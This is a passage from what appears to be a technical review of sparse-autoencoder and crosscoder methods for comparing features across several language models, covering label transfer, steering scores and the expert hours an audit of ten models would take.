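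Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) take a position in between in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. After they corrected the scores for chance agreement, similarity in the overall arrangement of the data mostly disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 aren't very close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports that reply. It found that agreement fell more than sixfold when the test required the models' distances to match ten times more closely.

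The link between a language model's capability and its similarity to an image model may depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their similarity to an image model at 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with similarity.

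The dispute is mainly about comparing images with text, but most audits compare language models with each other, where the evidence for common structure is much better. In Koepke and colleagues' large collections, pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, and Herbst and colleagues found scores of around 0.5. These scores make a shared dictionary plausible, but roughly half of the nearest neighbours still differ. An auditor would need to know whether the models have different features or give the same features different weight, and the scores don't show which.

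### Why the search stays pairwise

Nearly all of these tools compare two models, but a crosscoder can take more. An analyst can then compute each model's share of a latent's total decoder norm, as Yu and colleagues did with three models. With ten models, a feature common to all would have a share of about 0.1 in each, and a feature found in only three would have a share of about 0.33 in each of those. In principle, one crosscoder could therefore show which models have each feature without any pairwise comparison.

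However, the bias against exclusive features should get worse as models are added. Under the earlier assumptions, a feature common to ten models improves the loss by 20 and an exclusive one still by 2, so the advantage of shared features grows from twofold to tenfold. Reserving latents for every group of models also becomes impractical, because ten models form 1,023 possible groups and each would need its own part of the dictionary. If a designer reserves latents only for single models and for all ten together, a feature found in three models has to go into the part shared by all ten or appear three times, once for each model.

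An auditor who wants the differences between every pair of the ten models therefore still needs 45 comparisons. Suppose automated filters leave 50 candidates per pair and an expert spends 10 minutes testing each. The testing then takes a little over 8 hours per pair, or 375 hours in total. Comparing nine models with one reference, or each release with its predecessor, takes only 75 hours but has the drawbacks described earlier.

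The predecessor design suits these tools best if each release is a fine-tuned version of the last, because the coordinates then largely correspond. It also allows stage-wise diffing, in which researchers start the new model's dictionary from the old one and continue training, so features keep their numbers. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that this reveals features that have changed direction or become more specialized, whereas a single shared decoder would average such changes away. That objection applies more to GB-SAE's shared dictionary than to crosscoders. Stage-wise diffing requires all the models to have the same architecture, so it can't help an auditor who compares models from rival developers.

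## Does a label written once hold in every model, and how many hours does that save?

A shared dictionary saves labelling time only if a label written for a latent in one model also describes that latent in the others. Researchers often argue that it does by showing that the latent is active on the same passages in each model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because some methods produce that overlap whether or not the latent means the same thing in each model.

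### Agreement by construction

SPARC selects one set of latents for all the models, so a latent's activity will rise and fall together across them even if their encoders have learned unrelated things.

Suppose a joint vote selects a latent at 1% of text positions. Whenever it does, the latent's values in models A and B are independent of each other, and in both models they have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Over all positions, including the zeros, the correlation is

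(0.99 × 10²) / (0.99 × 10² + 5²) ≈ 0.80

The values are unrelated, and the vote produces the whole correlation. The same problem affects the concept overlap that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues reported for SPARC.

Ognev and colleagues respond by also measuring the correlation when each model selects its own latents.

| Method | Median correlation, joint vote | Median correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|
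| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

SPARC has the highest median under the joint vote, although that median covers only 7,194 latents, compared with 25,374 for SharedSAE. When the models select separately, SharedSAE has the highest median, 1.8 times that of the matched SAEs. In SharedSAE, 86% of latents have correlations above 0.5, compared with 35% in the matched SAEs. SPARC's zero reflects the rarely active latents outside its shared core.

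The result also holds outside the training text. The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia, which wasn't in SharedSAE's training data. When the researchers instead paired each latent with a random one of similar frequency, the correlation was about zero.

When each model chooses its latents alone, the vote is gone from the measurement, but it was still part of the training. Cross-reconstruction also still rewards an encoder for predicting features that only another model has. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimizes both the choice of latents and their values, but they point out that it never directly optimizes what the latents mean.

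Kim and colleagues don't use a joint vote, and two models in their common space still share about 24 of 32 active latents. But they had trained the space to bring activations for the same text together, so the method itself produces part of this agreement too. Their evidence about meaning consists of two examples, a latent for cardinal numbers and the one for nationalities.

### Scoring a label

To test the labels themselves, Ognev and colleagues used a set of measures from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. (Puri also led the work on *Atlas-Alignment*.) FADE uses a language model to compare a label with a latent in four ways:

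- Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the latent. The language model writes passages that fit the label, and the software compares the latent's activity on them with its activity on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness uses existing passages. The language model rates how clearly each one fits the label, and the software compares the latent's activity on passages that clearly fit with its activity on those that don't.
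- Purity is the average precision on the same rated passages. It is low if the latent is also strongly active on passages that don't fit.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's activity makes the model write more about the labelled concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

score = |2P − 1|

P is the share of comparisons in which the passage that fits the label activates the latent more than the other passage does. Guessing gives P = 0.5 and a score of 0. A score of 0.9 requires P = 0.95.

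For faithfulness, the software tries several strengths and records the highest share of outputs that contain the concept, R_max. With R₀ as the share when the latent is switched off, the score is

(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or 0 if no strength increases the share. An increase from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

A label can score well on some measures and badly on others. One latent in the FADE experiments activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Passages written from that label may be about clothing, which doesn't activate the latent, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that do activate the latent contain the word "belt". An expert can correct such a label by narrowing it.

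Ordinary labels are often unclear. Puri and colleagues used their evaluation method, FADE, to test two sets of automatically generated labels for published Gemma 2 2B SAEs. Average clarity was between 0.29 and 0.57, and labels for the larger dictionary scored lower. Average faithfulness was only 0.13 to 0.17. The language model that rates passages also makes mistakes. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of passages that didn't fit a label and 79% of those that clearly did, but on only 45% of borderline cases, which FADE discards.

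### Do labels carry over?

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents from SharedSAE: 20 common, 60 of medium frequency and 20 rare. A language model wrote one label for each latent, based on the passages that ranked highest in the joint vote. The researchers then scored each label separately in all four models, using text that had not been used to write it.

Only 10.6% of the label–model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. For dedicated SAEs labelled the same way, the figure was 4.1% to 10.2%, depending on the model. Sharing the dictionary therefore doesn't seem to make latents harder to label, but automatic labelling leaves most latents without a clear label in either case.

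The clear labels scored about as well as those for dedicated SAEs on responsiveness and purity. Their faithfulness was lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.32 to 0.41. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real one, because only about 40 label–model pairs passed the threshold for SharedSAE, and probably no more than about ten for each dedicated SAE.

To measure transfer, the researchers kept the labels that were clear in at least one model, which covered 17.2% of the latents. These labels had a mean clarity of 0.85 across all four models. That average includes the models in which each label was already found to be clear, so it overstates how well a label does in the others.

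The published percentages give a better estimate. If 10.6% of the label–model pairs were clear, and they all belonged to 17.2% of the latents, those latents had clear labels in about 2.5 of the four models on average (4 × 10.6 / 17.2). The clear pairs averaged 0.98, so an overall mean of 0.85 implies a mean of about 0.64 in the remaining models. So a label that is clear in one model is clear in about half of the others. In the rest it is imprecise, but no worse than the typical label for a dedicated SAE.

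The researchers also had the language model write a separate label from each model's own examples, which shows how a latent's meaning can differ between models. For latent 17068, the label was "marijuana or drug-related terms" from Qwen's examples and "food or drug-related terms" from OLMo's. For latent 20781, it was "word-initial uppercase fragment" for three models and "class or gourmet" for Llama. Some of these differences may come from the labelling rather than the models.

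Clarity scores were strongly correlated between models, at 0.93 for the labels based on the joint vote. A label that is bad in one model is therefore likely to be bad in the others, and an expert may be able to fix it for all of them at once. The correlation doesn't show that most labels are good, since a label that fails in every model also counts as agreement.

A separate test gave a much higher success rate. The researchers labelled 90 latents four times each, once from each model's most activating passages, and compared the labels only afterwards. For 88 latents, all four labels named the same concept, and the labels for the other two partly agreed. Fifteen of the 90 stood for abstract topics or patterns of discourse, so the result isn't limited to single words.

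However, these latents weren't typical, because the researchers had chosen most of them for being used by several models, having highly correlated activity across models, and not being tied to a single word. Many of the passages that activated a latent most were probably also the same in all four models, which makes similar labels likely. The result shows that software can find latents whose labels hold across models, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 32,768 latents would pass.

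Matching separate dictionaries can also preserve meaning for some latents. For ten categories of content, the researchers took the latents in each model that detected the category best and measured how well their counterparts in the other models detected it. With SharedSAE, the counterparts retained at least 99% of the average precision in every category. With matched dedicated SAEs, they retained more than 99% in five categories and 78% to 98% in the other five. Sharing may therefore have only a small advantage over matching for some of the best detectors of broad topics, but the advantage should be larger for latents that have no good match.

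### The same meaning doesn't guarantee the same use

Two models can have a latent for the same concept but use it differently when generating text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which influence what the model generates next, and scores each latent on both roles.

Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most favours. The researchers get this list by multiplying the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions.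 If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is the increase in this value compared with the unaltered model. For example, if strengthening the latent raises a listed token's probability from near zero to 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

One latent in Gemma 2 detects the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". Another latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it makes the model write about hair. In a sample of 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. Input features were most common in the first half of the network, and output features in the last third.

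Ognev and colleagues calculated these scores for labelled latents in SharedSAE and found a mean correlation between models of 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A latent that strongly affects one model's output is therefore more likely to affect another's, but the output score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

They also strengthened 280 selected latents in each model and recorded the 30 tokens that each latent promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The score probably understates the agreement, because they compared the tokens as strings. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. Other disagreements were real, especially for latents that detect fragments of words.

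Steering gave a similarly mixed result. The researchers strengthened each of 12 labelled latents in all four models while the models continued 16 prompts. At a moderate strength, the share of outputs containing the labelled concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4. Doubling the strength raised the share by 30 to 42 points but made the text noticeably less coherent. The latent for geological layers worked in all four models, and those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names and citation years never worked.

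An expert who wants to know what the models detect can therefore reuse a label more safely than one who wants to control them. The label "month names" may be correct in every model and still be useless for steering. Software can calculate Arad and colleagues' output score with a single run of the model per latent, so it can find promising latents in each model without expert time.

### The example with ten models, continued

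The earlier example had ten models, 200 latents from each, 5 minutes per label and 3 minutes per match. Analyzing the models separately took 617 expert hours when every pair was compared, or 257 when each model was compared only with one reference model. Now suppose the expert uses a shared dictionary and studies the same 200 latents in every model.

Writing 200 labels takes an expert 17 hours. The expert writes each label from examples in one model, then spends 3 minutes checking it in each of the other nine. Those 1,800 checks take 90 hours, for a total of 107 hours.

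| Expert hours | All pairs | One reference model | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 167 | 167 | 17 |
| Matching or checking | 450 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 617 | 257 | 107 |
| Total if the expert checks only a tenth | 212 | 176 | 26 |
| Added by an eleventh model | 117 | 27 | 10 |
| Total for 30 models | 4,850 | 790 | 307 |

The shared dictionary takes 510 fewer hours than comparing all pairs of models. Making nine comparisons instead of 45 saves 360 of those hours (71%), and using a reference model saves them too. Writing 200 labels instead of 2,000 saves the other 150. If a language model writes the labels and the expert spends one minute reviewing each, that 150-hour saving shrinks to 30 hours, with totals of 123 hours for the reference model and 93 for the shared dictionary.

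Using a reference model still has the drawbacks described earlier, such as missing features that several other models share but the reference lacks. A shared dictionary can include those features, which may be a better reason to use one than the hours saved.

Checking takes 84% of the time with the shared dictionary, and 95% with thirty models. For N models, the total in minutes is

200 × (5 + 3(N − 1))

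With three or more models, checking labels takes longer than writing them. The total time grows in proportion to N − 1 instead of the square of N, but each new model still adds 10 hours, even if it joins a frozen dictionary and needs no new labels.

### When labels fail

The 107 hours assume that every label passes its checks. If a fraction f of the checks fail, and the expert writes a new label each time, the total becomes

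107 + 150f hours

At f = 1, every model needs its own labels and the total is again 257 hours. If only two of 90 labels fail, as in the test on selected latents, the total is 110 hours. If half fail, as estimated from the clarity scores, it is 182 hours. That estimate uses a strict threshold and labels written by a language model, so an expert's labels might fail less often.

The same formula works for a reference model if the expert reuses labels for matched latents, with f as the share of latents in the other nine models that have no match. Lan and colleagues typically found that 20% matched, which makes f 0.8 and the total 227 hours. On these rough figures, the shared dictionary saves between 45 and 117 hours compared with a reference model, depending on how often labels and matches are correct.

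### Exclusive features and spot checks

The 200 shared latents don't include features that only one model has. If the expert also labels 40 exclusive latents per model, those 400 labels add 33 hours and bring the total to 140. Testing whether each latent is exclusive, at the 10 minutes each assumed earlier, would add another 67 hours.

SharedSAE couldn't supply 40 exclusive latents per model. Ognev and colleagues found 66 latents that each seemed to belong to one model and showed little or no correlation with the others. When they examined the encoders' scores before any selection, only 24 of the 66 were active in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. An expert who wants 40 per model would need another tool, such as a crosscoder with reserved latents.

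Checking a random tenth of the labels is enough to estimate how often they fail, and it cuts the 90 hours to 9 and the total without exclusive latents to 26. If the expert makes 180 random checks and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below 1.7% with 95% confidence, so up to about 30 of the 1,800 labels could still be wrong. If 18 checks fail, around 160 of the unchecked labels are probably wrong too, and the expert doesn't know which.

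The sample should cover every model equally, because failures may be concentrated in one of them. If 10% of the labels fail in one model, 20 checks of that model would find no failures about 12% of the time. An auditor who plans to act on a label, for example by using the latent to monitor a model, should check that label in that model whatever the sample shows.
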